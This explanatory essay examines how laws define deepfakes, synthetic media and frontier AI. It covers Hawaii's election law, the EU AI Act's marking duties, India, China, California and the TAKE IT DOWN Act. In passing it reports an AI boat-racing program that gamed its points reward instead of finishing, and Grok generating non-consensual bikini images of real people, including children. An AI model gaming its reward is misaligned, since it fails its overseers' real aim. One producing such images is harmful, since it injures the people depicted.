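# Writing Legal Definitions of Deepfakes, Frontier AI Models and Dangerous Capabilities

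## What a statutory definition does and how it misses

A statutory definition is the clause of a law that fixes the meaning of a key term and so determines which things, people or acts the law covers. Unlike most laws, laws on artificial intelligence (AI) can seldom rely on words that people already understand, because their central terms are new, and engineers, companies and legislators use them differently.

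A deepfake is an image, recording or video that software has generated or altered so that it realistically shows a person doing or saying something they never did, though statutes differ on the details. It is one kind of synthetic media, a term that covers all images, audio and video that software generates or alters. An AI model is the trained program underneath a product such as a chatbot, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) uses "frontier AI" for general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones. Legislators worry that some of these models have dangerous capabilities, such as an ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. Nobody can measure that ability directly, so several laws start from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations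 used to train the model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP).

### The definition and the clauses around it

A definition has no effect until another clause uses it. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) separates the clause that sets a law's scope ("this regulation applies to AI") from the clause that defines the term ("AI means..."). The operative rule states what people must or must not do, and other clauses exempt some of them and set the penalty for a breach.

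The definition "any digitally altered video of a real person" covers a forged confession, a political satire, a film whose studio has made an actor look younger, and a holiday clip with corrected colours. If a legislature used it in a rule requiring video apps to mark such clips as edited, with a small fine for companies that forget, the result would be many pointless labels. If the legislature used the same definition in a crime of publishing such clips, the satirist and the holidaymaker would become offenders. It could narrow the crime without changing the definition by exempting satire or requiring intent to deceive.

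US constitutional law follows roughly this pattern. The Congressional Research Service's *Freedom of Speech* (2024) notes that the Supreme Court tolerates more imprecision in laws with civil penalties than in criminal ones. Courts also apply a lenient test to some laws that require companies to disclose plain facts about their own products. The requirement must reasonably relate to preventing deception and must not be unduly burdensome. That test is for commercial disclosure, and a court may well be stricter with a law that makes a private satirist label a video, which also compels speech.

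The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US criminal statute of 1984, shows how loose wording that would do little damage in an office computer policy can do serious harm when it carries a criminal penalty. The Act punishes people who access a computer "without authorization" or exceed their authorized access. Winter and Bullock point out in *The Governance Misspecification Problem* that a literal reading makes it a crime to share a password with a partner or check social media at work. Before courts narrowed the meaning of these phrases, prosecutors charged several people for breaking a website's terms of service or an employer's computer rules.

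Sometimes a law's main definition matters little. Aspen Digital, which published a handbook of legal AI definitions, notes that related terms such as "developer" or "high-risk system" often determine who has duties and when. In a later revision of his paper, Schuett called the term "AI" in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act an "empty shell" because the substance was in two annexes, one listing techniques and the other listing high-risk uses.

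### Over-reach and under-reach

Lawyers usually call a definition "over-inclusive" when it covers things the law had no reason to regulate, and "under-inclusive" when it misses things the law was meant to regulate. One definition can be both, as an example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that 1,000 altered clips circulate in a state, and that 100 of them do the kind of harm its legislature wants to prevent. Bill A covers "any digitally altered clip", so it covers all 100 harmful clips, but they are only 10% of the clips it covers. The other 900 are over-reach. Bill B covers clips "made by" one named technique. It covers 40 clips, of which 30 (75%) are harmful. The other 10 are over-reach, because the technique also has harmless uses. Bill B covers only 30% of the harmful clips, and the 70 it misses are under-reach.

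Which bill is better depends on what the law imposes, as well as on the two percentages. If it only requires a label, 900 mistakes do little harm and the 70 missed harms look like the bigger failure, but 900 mistakes are intolerable if it sends people to prison. Drafters can also combine elements. Adding a second element with "and" can only remove clips from the definition, which reduces over-reach but risks more under-reach. Adding one with "or" can only bring more clips in. Schuett favours combinations that use "and", and gives the example of a law limited to facial recognition systems that police use and that rest on one particular machine-learning method.

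### Proxies, and how a rule drifts from its purpose

"Made by a named technique" is a proxy, meaning something easy to establish that stands in for something hard to establish, in this case harm. Winter and Bullock illustrate this with a rule that the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made famous, "no vehicles in the park". The rule bans too much if its purpose is to spare visitors diesel fumes, since many vehicles emit none, and too little if its purpose is to stop loud music, since most loudspeakers are not in vehicles. A crude proxy can still be worth having. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Frederick Schauer, "Speed Limit 55" is easier to obey and enforce than "drive safely", even though some drivers are safe at 60 and others dangerous at 50.

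Winter and Bullock use the term "governance misspecification" for what results when a rule relies on a proxy and the proxy fails. They take the word "misspecification" from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points instead of its place in the race. The program learned to circle, collecting bonuses and hitting other boats, and never finished. In law, a statute's purpose corresponds to winning the race, its text to the points, and the effects of enforcing it to what the boat did.

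Their case studies show three ways a definition can fail. In the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, Congress set royalties on digital recording equipment because it expected digital tape to dominate home recording. The Act's definition of a digital musical recording excluded anything stored on an object that also held computer programs, and so excluded music on hard drives. The law was obsolete less than six years after it was enacted. When the record industry sued the maker of an early MP3 player, a federal appeals court held that the Act did not cover the device.

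Nevada made the opposite mistake in 2011. Winter and Bullock recount that its pioneering statute on driverless cars defined "autonomous vehicle" so loosely that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and start again with a more detailed definition.

US export controls on supercomputers failed because their definition did not keep up with the technology. In 1991 the government set the threshold at 195 million theoretical operations per second. As commercial machines got faster, it raised the threshold to 1,500 million in 1994, 7,000 million in 1996 and, after several more steps, 85,000 million in 2000. By then anyone could link cheap computers into a cluster that outperformed most supercomputers. The measure no longer reflected the danger, but the government kept using it until 2006.

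The people a rule governs can also cause drift. In the clip example, suppose the makers of 15 of the 30 harmful clips that Bill B catches switch to a newer technique it doesn't cover. Bill B now catches 25 clips, 15 of them harmful. The harmful share of its catches falls from 75% to 60%, and the share of all harmful clips it catches falls from 30% to 15%, though its text hasn't changed. In *AI's Measurement Trap*, Gasser et al. (2026) describe the same pressure on AI testing, where developers now organise whole pipelines around scoring well on standard tests. In their view, the usual remedy of building a better test each time always lags behind a process that regulators have helped to create.

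Frontier model laws face this problem twice, because they use training compute as a proxy for capability and capability as a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, from the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, warns that definitions with nested proxies are especially prone to stop serving their purpose.

One response is to do without the proxy. Winter and Bullock cite the Sherman Act, the foundation of US antitrust law, which simply declares agreements in restraint of trade illegal. Aspen Digital similarly advises legislators to consider whether they need to define AI at all, since discrimination, deception and unsafe products all predate it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) goes further and disputes the assumption that fast technical change calls for equally fast lawmaking. These arguments are strongest where a court can recognise the harm afterwards,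 as with fraud. They help less with a law that requires safety tests before a model's release, because somebody has to know beforehand which models to test.

### Precise rules and open standards

That problem of knowing beforehand lies behind the old choice between rules and standards in legal drafting. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, distinguishes them by when the law gets its content. For example, a rule lists the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard forbids releasing "hazardous substances" and leaves a court to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous. The difference is one of degree. A standard works much like a rule if everybody knows that courts will follow a particular government study, and a precedent turns part of a standard into a rule.

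*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) explains that a rule usually takes more work to write, while a standard takes more work for people to interpret before they act and for courts to apply afterwards. Rules therefore suit common conduct, because the drafter does the work once and thousands of people benefit. Standards suit conduct so varied that any given case may never recur. Kaplow also notes that precise rules are easier to plan around, which matters wherever people try to get round the law, as in tax.

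This reasoning favours precise rules for deepfakes, because the people who post altered clips are numerous and rarely consult a lawyer. Frontier developers are few, well advised and in constant contact with government, so Schuett and colleagues recommend that regulators begin with broad principles for frontier AI, supervise closely how companies apply them, and write more specific rules as knowledge grows. Their advice rests on several assumptions, including that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast and that developers can cope with the uncertainty. They accept that if these assumptions are wrong, relying more on rules may be better. Even their approach needs a fairly definite rule for which companies must follow the principles.

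### Schuett's criteria

Schuett turned these scattered considerations into a checklist for legal definitions, drawn from EU and US law.

| Criterion | What a good definition does | Source of the demand |
|---|---|---|
| Over-inclusiveness | Leaves out cases that the law's aim gives no reason to regulate | Proportionality |
| Under-inclusiveness | Takes in the cases that the aim calls for | Effectiveness |
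| Precision | Gives a clear yes or no for a particular case | Legal certainty; US vagueness doctrine |
| Understandability | Follows ordinary usage, so that a non-expert can in principle apply it | Legal certainty; US vagueness doctrine |
| Practicability | Lets people decide with little effort, from information they normally have | Good legislative practice |
| Flexibility | Relies on elements unlikely to change soon | Good legislative practice |

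He found that existing definitions of "AI" did poorly against this list, except on flexibility. A definition based on achieving goals covers harmless game-playing programs but excludes a self-driving car that cannot reliably recognise pedestrians, because the car does not achieve its goal. He proposed that legislators instead define the sources of risk: how a system is made, what people use it for, or what it can do. He rated all three approaches as precise, understandable and practicable, but thought none would avoid under-reach by itself and only definitions by use would avoid over-reach. He preferred definitions by capability for their flexibility, since today's techniques may disappear.

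Schuett calls the ratings subjective, and the rating for capabilities seems too high. His examples are easy to judge, such as whether a machine can physically move things. Whether a model gives meaningful help with a weapon is harder to judge because it is a matter of degree. Schuett also doubts that anyone could define human-level general intelligence without serious vagueness.

### How courts test a definition

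Video and audio count as speech under the First Amendment, so US courts apply free speech tests to deepfake laws, including those on elections. The Congressional Research Service sets out the main tests.

*Strict scrutiny* generally applies to laws that single out speech by its subject or message. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is the least restrictive way of doing so, and it rarely succeeds. The law must be "neither seriously underinclusive nor seriously overinclusive", so the 900 harmless clips that Bill A covers and the 70 clips that Bill B misses would count against those bills. Laws that restrict speech regardless of its content, and most limits on advertising, face a milder test called intermediate scrutiny.

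Under the *overbreadth* doctrine, a court can void a whole law if its unconstitutional applications substantially outweigh its constitutional ones, even if the challenger's own conduct was punishable. In 2010 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on commercial depictions of animal cruelty because it also covered hunting videos. Since *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), courts must consider the full range of a law's applications, not only the typical ones. Counting unconstitutional applications differs from the count in the clip example because the Constitution protects some harmful speech and permits some burdens on harmless speech.

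A law is void for *vagueness* if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it invites arbitrary enforcement. In 1971 the US Supreme Court struck down an ordinance against gathering on a pavement and behaving in a manner "annoying to persons passing by", because people differ in what annoys them. A few doubtful cases at the edge do not make a law vague, and neither does breadth. A definition that covers "any digitally altered clip" is broad but clear.

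A *mental-state requirement*, or scienter, specifies what a person must have known, intended or recklessly ignored to be liable; a law without one imposes strict liability. This element of the offence can decide whether a law survives the other tests. In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the Supreme Court considered a federal crime of encouraging or inducing illegal immigration. SCOTUSblog reports that the majority read those verbs in their traditional criminal-law sense, which requires a person to intentionally solicit or facilitate an act they know to be unlawful. The statute did not state that intent explicitly, but this narrower reading kept it from being overbroad.

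EU legislation must respect proportionality, which bars measures that go further than their aims require, and legal certainty, which entitles people to know exactly what their obligations are. Both principles apply whether or not a law touches speech, so a challenger can invoke them against definitions of both frontier models and deepfakes. Schuett, a civil lawyer, remarks that colleagues in civil-law countries tend to want the definition in the statute, while common lawyers are more used to courts working one out case by case.

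## Defining synthetic media by how it was made

A technique clause limits a legal definition to content made in a certain way. It appeals to drafters because it seems to separate AI fakes from the forged photographs that existed long before AI, and because a law limited to AI fakes leaves ordinary retouching alone. But techniques change quickly, and the harm a fake does seldom depends on the tool used to make it.

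Four items about an imaginary mayor and her town show how far the clauses differ:

- a real photo of the mayor whose colours an AI tool has corrected
- a fake photo of her taking a bribe, which someone assembled by hand in editing software without any AI
- a realistic landscape that an image generator produced from a written description
- a cloned voice, meaning AI-generated audio of the mayor announcing something she never announced

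### Hawaii's technique clause

Hawaii's Act 191 of 2024 restricted "materially deceptive media" in election seasons. To meet the definition, an item had to be an advertisement, show a person saying or doing something they had not said or done, and be convincing to a reasonable viewer. It also had to be made with generative adversarial networks or a similar technique, with "artificial intelligence", or with "digital technology".

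In a generative adversarial network, one neural network produces images while another classifies images as real or generated, and training them against each other improves both. The method was prominent in the late 2010s, but by 2024 the leading image generators mostly used diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The Act's fallback wording covered any other technique that "translates a source image into another image" by means of machine learning, deep learning "and convolutional neural networks". This excluded generators that work from a written description, because they have no source image, and voice cloning, which involves no image. Read literally, the "and" also requires a convolutional network, a design that some newer generators have dropped.

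Using the term "artificial intelligence", which the Act defined, keeps the definition from becoming outdated. It covers the landscape and the cloned voice whatever AI method produced them, but it does not cover the bribe photo, which could harm the mayor as much as any AI fake.

The phrase "digital technology", which the Act left undefined, covers the bribe photo and nearly everything else. In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii agreed with the challengers in its *Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the phrase "could encompass any alteration of an image, no matter how minor". The court gave this as one reason for finding the Act overbroad, and barred state officials from enforcing the Act.

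That finding deserves somewhat less weight because the court had already held that the Act failed strict scrutiny on other grounds. The Act's other elements would also have excluded the colour-corrected photo, since the mayor really did what it shows. The phrase "digital technology" did less to widen the Act than to stop the technique clause from excluding anything much, since practically every image online fits the phrase, including everything the two narrower phrases cover. A court could have read the phrase more narrowly in light of the other two, but then the Act would no longer have covered the bribe photo.

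Other AI laws have become outdated in a similar way. *Defining Technologies of our Time*, the Aspen Digital handbook (Adams, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), recounts that the arrival of ChatGPT in 2022 prompted efforts to modify definitions of AI that were based on what systems could do. Definitions of "automated decision system" that did not depend on any particular technology needed no update.

### The EU's two definitions

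The EU's AI Act uses the technique clause twice. Article 50(2) requires providers, the companies that supply AI systems, to put a machine-readable mark in synthetic audio, images, video and text. Article 50(4) requires deployers, those who use such systems professionally, to tell the public when content is a "deep fake". Both duties took effect on 2 August 2026, though providers had until 2 December to make older systems comply, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

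Article 3(60) sets three conditions for a deep fake. The image, recording or video must be "AI-generated or manipulated", it must resemble "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events", and it must wrongly appear genuine or true to a person. The first condition concerns technique but names no specific method. Under that condition, the definition covers the cloned voice but excludes the bribe photo, however convincing the photo is.

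Whether the definition covers the landscape depends on the word "existing". In its guidelines on Article 50, the European Commission (2026) reads it to include anything that "can plausibly exist". A sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower falls outside the definition. An invented but realistic valley would fall within it if someone passed it off as a travel photo, but not if it were scenery in a video game, where nobody expects a real place. This reading serves the aim of preventing deception, but it stretches the text. Most people would take "existing places" to mean real places, and the guidelines do not bind the courts.

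The marking duty in Article 50(2) has no realism test, so the landscape needs a mark wherever it appears. What keeps the duty from covering every AI-assisted file is a pair of exclusions. Providers need not mark output where the system performs "an assistive function for standard editing", or where it does not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The European Commission gives examples on both sides:

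| No mark needed | Mark needed |
|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar correction | Summaries, and rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning |
| Minor colour correction, cropping and sharpening | Extreme colour or contrast changes that alter the message |
| Blurring faces; turning black-and-white pictures into colour | Replacing a face; changing a person's body shape or skin colour |
| Custom voices that help people with disabilities communicate | Realistic speech in a specific person's voice |

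The exclusions sensibly depend on what an edit does to the content, since the same AI tool can brighten a photo or darken a suspect's skin. But this reintroduces the kind of judgement that a technique clause was supposed to avoid. Whether the provider's system used AI is a simple question of fact, but the Commission accepts that whether an alteration is substantial "requires a case-specific assessment". A provider must build that assessment into software that handles millions of files.

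A voluntary code of practice sets out how providers and deployers can comply. The Commission published it on 10 June 2026 and found it adequate on 8 July. The EU's AI Board endorsed that assessment the next day (Morais Leitão, *Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). Trade associations complained in a letter published by the software industry group BSA (2026) that the draft guidelines went beyond "the letter and spirit" of the Act. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) objected that the code leaves its most meaningful safeguards optional.

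### India, China and California

India's final rules differ greatly from the draft. In October 2025 the government proposed to define "synthetically generated information" as any information that someone creates or alters "using a computer resource" so that it reasonably appears authentic or true. That wording is about as broad as Hawaii's "digital technology". The proposed definition included text and had no exception for routine editing. The draft also required a label covering at least 10% of a picture, or the first 10% of an audio clip.

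The final rules, in force since 20 February 2026, kept the "computer resource" wording but narrowed the rest of the definition. They cover only audio and visual content that appears real and depicts a person or event in a way that viewers would probably take for the real thing. They exclude routine or good-faith editing, such as colour adjustment, noise reduction and compression, provided it does not materially change the meaning. Separate exclusions cover ordinary documents, teaching materials and accessibility work. The final rules also replaced the 10% rule with a requirement that labels be prominent.

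The bribe photo counts under these rules but would not in the EU. The landscape probably does not count, because it shows neither a person nor an event.

China did the opposite and built its rules around the technology. Its 2023 deep synthesis rules define deep synthesis as the use of generative or synthetic algorithms, "such as deep learning and virtual reality", to make text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. They also give an open-ended list of examples, from face swapping to image enhancement. The words "such as" protect the definition from going out of date as Hawaii's list did, but including image enhancement brings in much harmless editing. The labelling measures that took effect in September 2025 refer simply to content that AI technology generates or synthesises. They require a hidden label in the file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with it, and in many cases a visible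 or audible label too.

Neither set of Chinese rules includes realism in its basic definition, though the 2023 rules require conspicuous labels only for services that might confuse or mislead the public. The colour-corrected photo therefore probably falls within the technology they cover, but the bribe photo does not.

California's AI Transparency Act, in force since August 2026, defines a generative AI system as one that produces synthetic content emulating the structure and characteristics of its training data. The Act applies to providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, offer users a visible one, and supply a free detection tool. The definition mentions text, but these disclosure duties do not cover text.

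The user threshold limits the burden on small developers but exempts a voice-cloning service with 50,000 users, even if fraudsters favour it. The EU has no such threshold. Conventus Law points out in *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* that Article 50(2) depends on what a system does, not on its scale.

The Hawaii rows below apply only the technique clause, leaving aside the Act's other elements.

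| Definition | Colour-corrected photo | Hand-edited bribe photo | Generated landscape | Cloned voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii: adversarial networks and similar | Only if the tool uses a listed method | No | Usually no | Usually no |
| Hawaii: "artificial intelligence" | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hawaii: "digital technology" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU: "deep fake" | No | No | If passed off as real | Yes, if it misleads |
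| EU: marking duty | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| India: final rules | No | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| China: AI-generated content | Probably | No | Yes | Yes |
| California: large providers | Arguable | No | Yes | Yes |

### The dispute over watermarked text

The EU's marking duty was hardest to apply to text, because people constantly copy, edit and mix it. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced that its new models would watermark their text to comply with Article 50. The watermark would apply worldwide because Anthropic had no durable way to limit it to Europe.

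In *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), Anthropic explains that a language model often has several acceptable next words and picks among them at random. The watermark replaces the random number used for that pick with one derived from a secret key and the preceding few words. Suppose, to simplify, that a model rates "grey" and "overcast" as equally likely. The key might select "grey" in one sentence and "overcast" in the next, so each still appears about half the time. Over 100 such choices, text from another source would match the key's selections about 50 times by chance, while unedited text from the watermarked model would match all 100. Short passages contain too few choices to show reliably whether the model wrote them.

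The blogger John Gruber attacked the scheme in Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026). Gruber argues that no two synonyms mean quite the same thing, so a system that favours some words to leave a watermark must sometimes choose a worse one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies that the choice was already random and that the odds of each word do not change. Mowshowitz has the better argument on this point, because Gruber describes a method that makes certain words more likely, and Anthropic's does not. Google had also compared about 20 million marked and unmarked responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings. Gruber fairly objects that a thumbs-up button is a crude measure of prose, but Mowshowitz's argument about the odds does not depend on those ratings.

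The legal objection is stronger. Gruber quotes the developer James Padolsey, who argues that a blanket mark "discards distinctions the law expressly attempted to preserve". The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) points out that Claude's mark can attach to a grammar fix that the EU exempts, while a publisher can run an article written entirely by AI without a label if a named person takes responsibility for it.

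Part of this contrast comes from treating two duties as one. The visible label means that nobody has taken editorial responsibility for a text on a matter of public interest. The hidden mark means that a machine helped produce the text, and the provider must still add it even if an editor approves the text. Anthropic adds that when Claude lightly proofreads a text, few of the words are Claude's own choices, which leaves little to carry a mark. Anthropic more clearly goes beyond the law with translations, which it marks because Claude chooses every word, even though the Commission lists AI translations among the exempt edits.

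The law professor Lilian Edwards (2026), in *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?*, defends the company. An exemption means a provider need not mark edited text, which "is not the same as saying it cannot". Edwards thinks a ban on marking text not wholly written by AI would make Article 50(2) almost useless, since it aims to alert readers that AI may have been involved. Monash Lens, in *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, warns that readers may instead treat the mark as proof of wrongdoing, even when a writer had good reason to use AI.

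The mark also fails to identify some text that it should. Edwards notes that a developer has already released a tool to strip it, and that heavy rewriting weakens it. Someone determined to cheat can use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without a watermark. Mowshowitz favours the scheme but accepts that the worst offenders will remove the mark and might then cite its absence in their defence. These failures do not necessarily put a provider in breach, because the Act requires marks to be robust only "as far as this is technically feasible". Its duties also do not apply to people who merely make removal tools.

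### When the technique belongs in the definition

A technique clause works well in a duty to mark the output of AI generators, because the duty is meant to tell the public that AI made the content, and the clause tests for exactly that. The provider can also apply the clause easily, since it knows what its system does and doesn't have to trace the history of each file. Marking too much usually does little harm, as long as people do not read the mark as an accusation. Even here, "AI" is a safer term than any particular method, given how quickly Hawaii's list became outdated.

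The same clause works poorly in laws against fraud, defamation or electoral deception. The bribe photo harms the mayor in the same way whether its maker used an image generator or edited it by hand. Limiting the offence to AI lets people avoid liability by switching tools. It also requires the victim to prove that AI was used, often in a file whose origin she cannot trace. Edwards expects lawyers to cast doubt on watermarks as evidence by pointing to tools that remove them.

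One argument for singling out AI is that it lets one person make thousands of convincing fakes cheaply. That may justify extra duties for the companies that supply the tools, but it is a weak reason to excuse an equally harmful fake made by hand.

For these harms, a drafter can leave out the technique or use a phrase as broad as India's "computer resource". Either way, only the law's other elements limit its scope. In Hawaii's Act those elements were also broad, and the state conceded that the Act could cover a direct message that only one person saw.

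## Defining synthetic media by how real it looks

Apart from the technique used to make a picture, legislators writing laws against sexual deepfakes have mostly considered how real it looks and whether the person in it consented. A realism test requires that a reasonable person would take the content for authentic. A judge or jury has to estimate how this imagined, sensible member of the public would react.

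The main US example is the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). It makes it a federal crime to publish certain intimate images, real or fake, and requires online platforms to remove intimate images on request.

### What counts as a digital forgery

The Act's term for a fake intimate image is "digital forgery", and an image must meet four conditions to be one.

The image must show at least part of an identifiable individual, with a face, likeness or other distinguishing feature, such as a birthmark, displayed "in connection with" it. A nude with no head and no recognisable mark doesn't qualify, but it might if it is posted beside an ordinary portrait, because the face is then displayed in connection with it. In a face swap, the Act protects the person whose body is used, often a pornographic performer, only if something like a tattoo identifies her.

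It must be an intimate visual depiction, a term the Act takes from a 2022 law that lets people sue over leaked intimate images. Broadly, the term means images of exposed genitals or female nipples, or of sexually explicit conduct. It excludes sound recordings and most pictures of people in swimwear. The swimwear exclusion became important around the start of 2026, when the chatbot Grok would generate images of real people, including children, in bikinis without their consent (Masnick, Beadon and Pfefferkorn, 2026).

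The content must be made with software, AI or "any other computer-generated or technological means". This wording is about as broad as India's term "computer resource", so it covers a fake that someone assembled by hand in editing software.

Finally, under the realism test, it must be "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction" of that individual when "viewed as a whole by a reasonable person". This standard is demanding, and a fake with an obvious sixth finger would probably fail. But the test covers only how the picture looks, so a realistic fake of a head of state posing for a pornographic website could pass even though few people would believe it had happened.

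### Consent and the rest of the offence

Publishing a forgery of an adult is a crime only if the person did not consent. The Act defines consent as an "affirmative, conscious, and voluntary authorization", free from force, fraud, misrepresentation or coercion. A person who agrees to an image being created, or who sends it to somebody, has not thereby consented to its publication.

Whether the person depicted consented is a better guide to harm than any feature of the image. An actress might license a realistic AI double for a sex scene, and a stranger might make a nearly identical clip without asking her. Only the stranger's clip wrongs her, but nobody could tell by looking which one she had agreed to. The drawback of relying on consent is that platforms and third parties can't tell whether she gave it unless they ask.

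Three more elements narrow the adult offence. The forgery must depict something that the person did not voluntarily expose in a public or commercial setting and that is not a matter of public concern. Publication must also be intended to cause harm or actually cause it, and the harm can be psychological, financial or reputational. Since actual harm is enough without intent to harm, someone who knowingly publishes a forgery as a joke can be guilty if it harms the victim.

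The clause on voluntary exposure is awkward to apply to forgeries. The Act uses the same words for real photographs, where they make sense, but a forged scene never took place, so the person shown can hardly have exposed it. A defendant who faked a nude of an actress might still argue that she had already shown her body on screen. Prosecutors would answer that she had never exposed herself in the forged scene, which seems the better reading.

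For depictions of minors, the Act drops the requirements concerning consent, public concern and proof of harm, and instead requires an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. Both offences have exceptions for police work, legal proceedings, medicine, good-faith reporting and people who publish images of themselves.

### The removal duty

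Since 19 May 2026 the Act has also required platforms that mainly host users' content to remove an intimate image, and known identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. Several of the limits on the crime do not apply to this duty. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces it, and the FTC (2026) announced that its chairman had written to the largest platforms shortly before the deadline.

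| Element | Crime: forgery of an adult | Crime: forgery of a minor | Removal duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable person in an intimate depiction | Required | Required | Required |
| Indistinguishable from an authentic image | Required | Required | Not mentioned |
| Lack of consent | Required | Not an element | Required, but the request need only state a good-faith belief |
| Not voluntarily exposed; not of public concern | Required | Not an element | Not mentioned |
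| Harm or bad purpose | Intended or actual harm | Intent to abuse, humiliate, harass, degrade or arouse | Not mentioned |
| Maximum penalty | 2 years in prison | 3 years in prison | $53,088 per violation |

The removal duty probably covers fakes, since the Act defines a "digital forgery" as a kind of "intimate visual depiction", and the FTC's chairman includes AI-generated images when he explains the law to the public. The text leaves some doubt because the removal section uses only the term "intimate visual depiction", which comes from a 2022 law. NAAG's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*, from the association of US attorneys general, describes it as unsettled whether that earlier law applies to forgeries.

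That reading is awkward because the realism test does not apply to fakes if they count simply as intimate depictions. Suppose a cartoonist posts a crude drawing of a naked mayor to mock her budget. The drawing could not be a digital forgery, so publishing it would not be a crime under the Act, but the mayor could plausibly demand its removal. *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, likewise warns that the removal system may cover more content than the crime does.

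Platforms also have a financial reason to remove doubtful material. The Act protects them when they remove content in good faith, based on facts that make its unlawful publication apparent, even if the content later proves lawful. If a platform thinks a request has a one-in-ten chance of being valid, it faces an expected penalty of up to about $5,300 for refusing and usually nothing for complying.

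The FTC has sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer nudification tools, which turn a picture of a real person into a realistic picture exposing intimate parts. The agency faulted the companies for having no process for victims to request removal. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) was still asking the public to report unresponsive platforms.

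### The first prosecutions

Early criminal cases have involved prolific offenders and have done little to clarify the realism test. James Strahler of Ohio, the first person convicted under the Act, received 15 years in September 2026 (Cole, 2026, *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*). Since the Act allows at most two years for a forgery of an adult, most of that sentence must be for his other crimes, which included cyberstalking and producing obscene images of child sexual abuse.

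Strahler's case would have been a good test of the Act's reasonable-person standard, but he pleaded guilty, so no jury had to apply it. Beck, in *Fake Images and Real Victims*, reports that one victim could see that the AI images of her were wrong because they looked glossy and mismatched, and the body was not like hers. A stranger might have noticed the gloss but could not have known about the body, and the Act does not specify whether its reasonable person has ever met the victim.

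In May 2026 prosecutors in New York charged two more men, Cornelius Shannon and Arturo Hernandez. The Justice Department's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that Shannon posted at least 360 albums depicting about 90 women, and that Hernandez posted about 113 albums depicting about 50, some of them private individuals.

### Images with no real child

The Supreme Court ruled on a law based on appearance long before deepfakes. In 1996 Congress extended the federal ban on child pornography to any image that "is, or appears to be," of a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct. This wording covered computer-generated pictures that involved no child. The Court struck down the provision in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002).

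Law.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026), the text of a federal appeals court opinion, sets out the Supreme Court's reasoning. The Court had allowed states to ban child sexual abuse material, even when it was not legally obscene, because making it abuses a child, each copy records that abuse, and sales fund the production of more. These reasons do not apply to an image made without a child. The government argued that offenders could use such images to groom children, that the images would encourage abusers, that a ban would help shrink the market for real material, and that prosecutors would struggle to prove which images were real. The Court rejected all four arguments, holding on the last that lawful speech does not lose its protection "merely because it resembles" unlawful speech.

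The Court did not rule on altered photographs of real children, but it distinguished them, remarking that they "implicate the interests of real children". That distinction helps the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which covers a forgery only if it shows an identifiable person. FIRE, a free speech organisation, compares the Act to the 1996 law that the Court struck down in 2002. The comparison is a weak objection to the Act's criminal offence, because the 1996 wording did not require a real victim. FIRE's concern about broad language is a stronger objection to the Act's removal duty.

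Congress responded in 2003 with a provision that covers obscene visual depictions "of any kind", including drawings and cartoons, of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. The minor need not exist, and the test for obscenity does not depend on how real the image looks. A work is obscene if it appeals to a prurient interest in sex by community standards, depicts sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

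Anderegg allegedly used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make photorealistic child abuse images and sent some to a minor. The government conceded that the images showed no actual child. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit upheld the dismissal of the possession charge because a 1969 precedent protects possessing obscene material at home. A 1990 exception covers material made with real children, but the judges found that the 2002 decision had already rejected every reason the government gave for extending it. The charges of producing, distributing and transferring the images remain. Two of the three judges wrote separately that new Supreme Court guidance would help courts now that generated images are virtually indistinguishable from real ones.

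Under current law, two images that look the same can have different legal status in a person's home because a child was abused to make one of them, and a definition based on appearance could not distinguish them.

### Three hard cases

An obvious cartoon is not a digital forgery, even if it is cruel to the person it shows. The 2003 provision can still apply if the cartoon is obscene and depicts a child. A jury convicted Eddie Seaton of receiving obscene images that he described as anime, and the Eighth Circuit held in *United States v. Eddie Seaton* that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, whether the children depicted are real or fictional. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, his lawyers, Hall and Carpenter (2026), asked the Supreme Court to review the conviction, stressing that the drawing showed no "real or real looking person".

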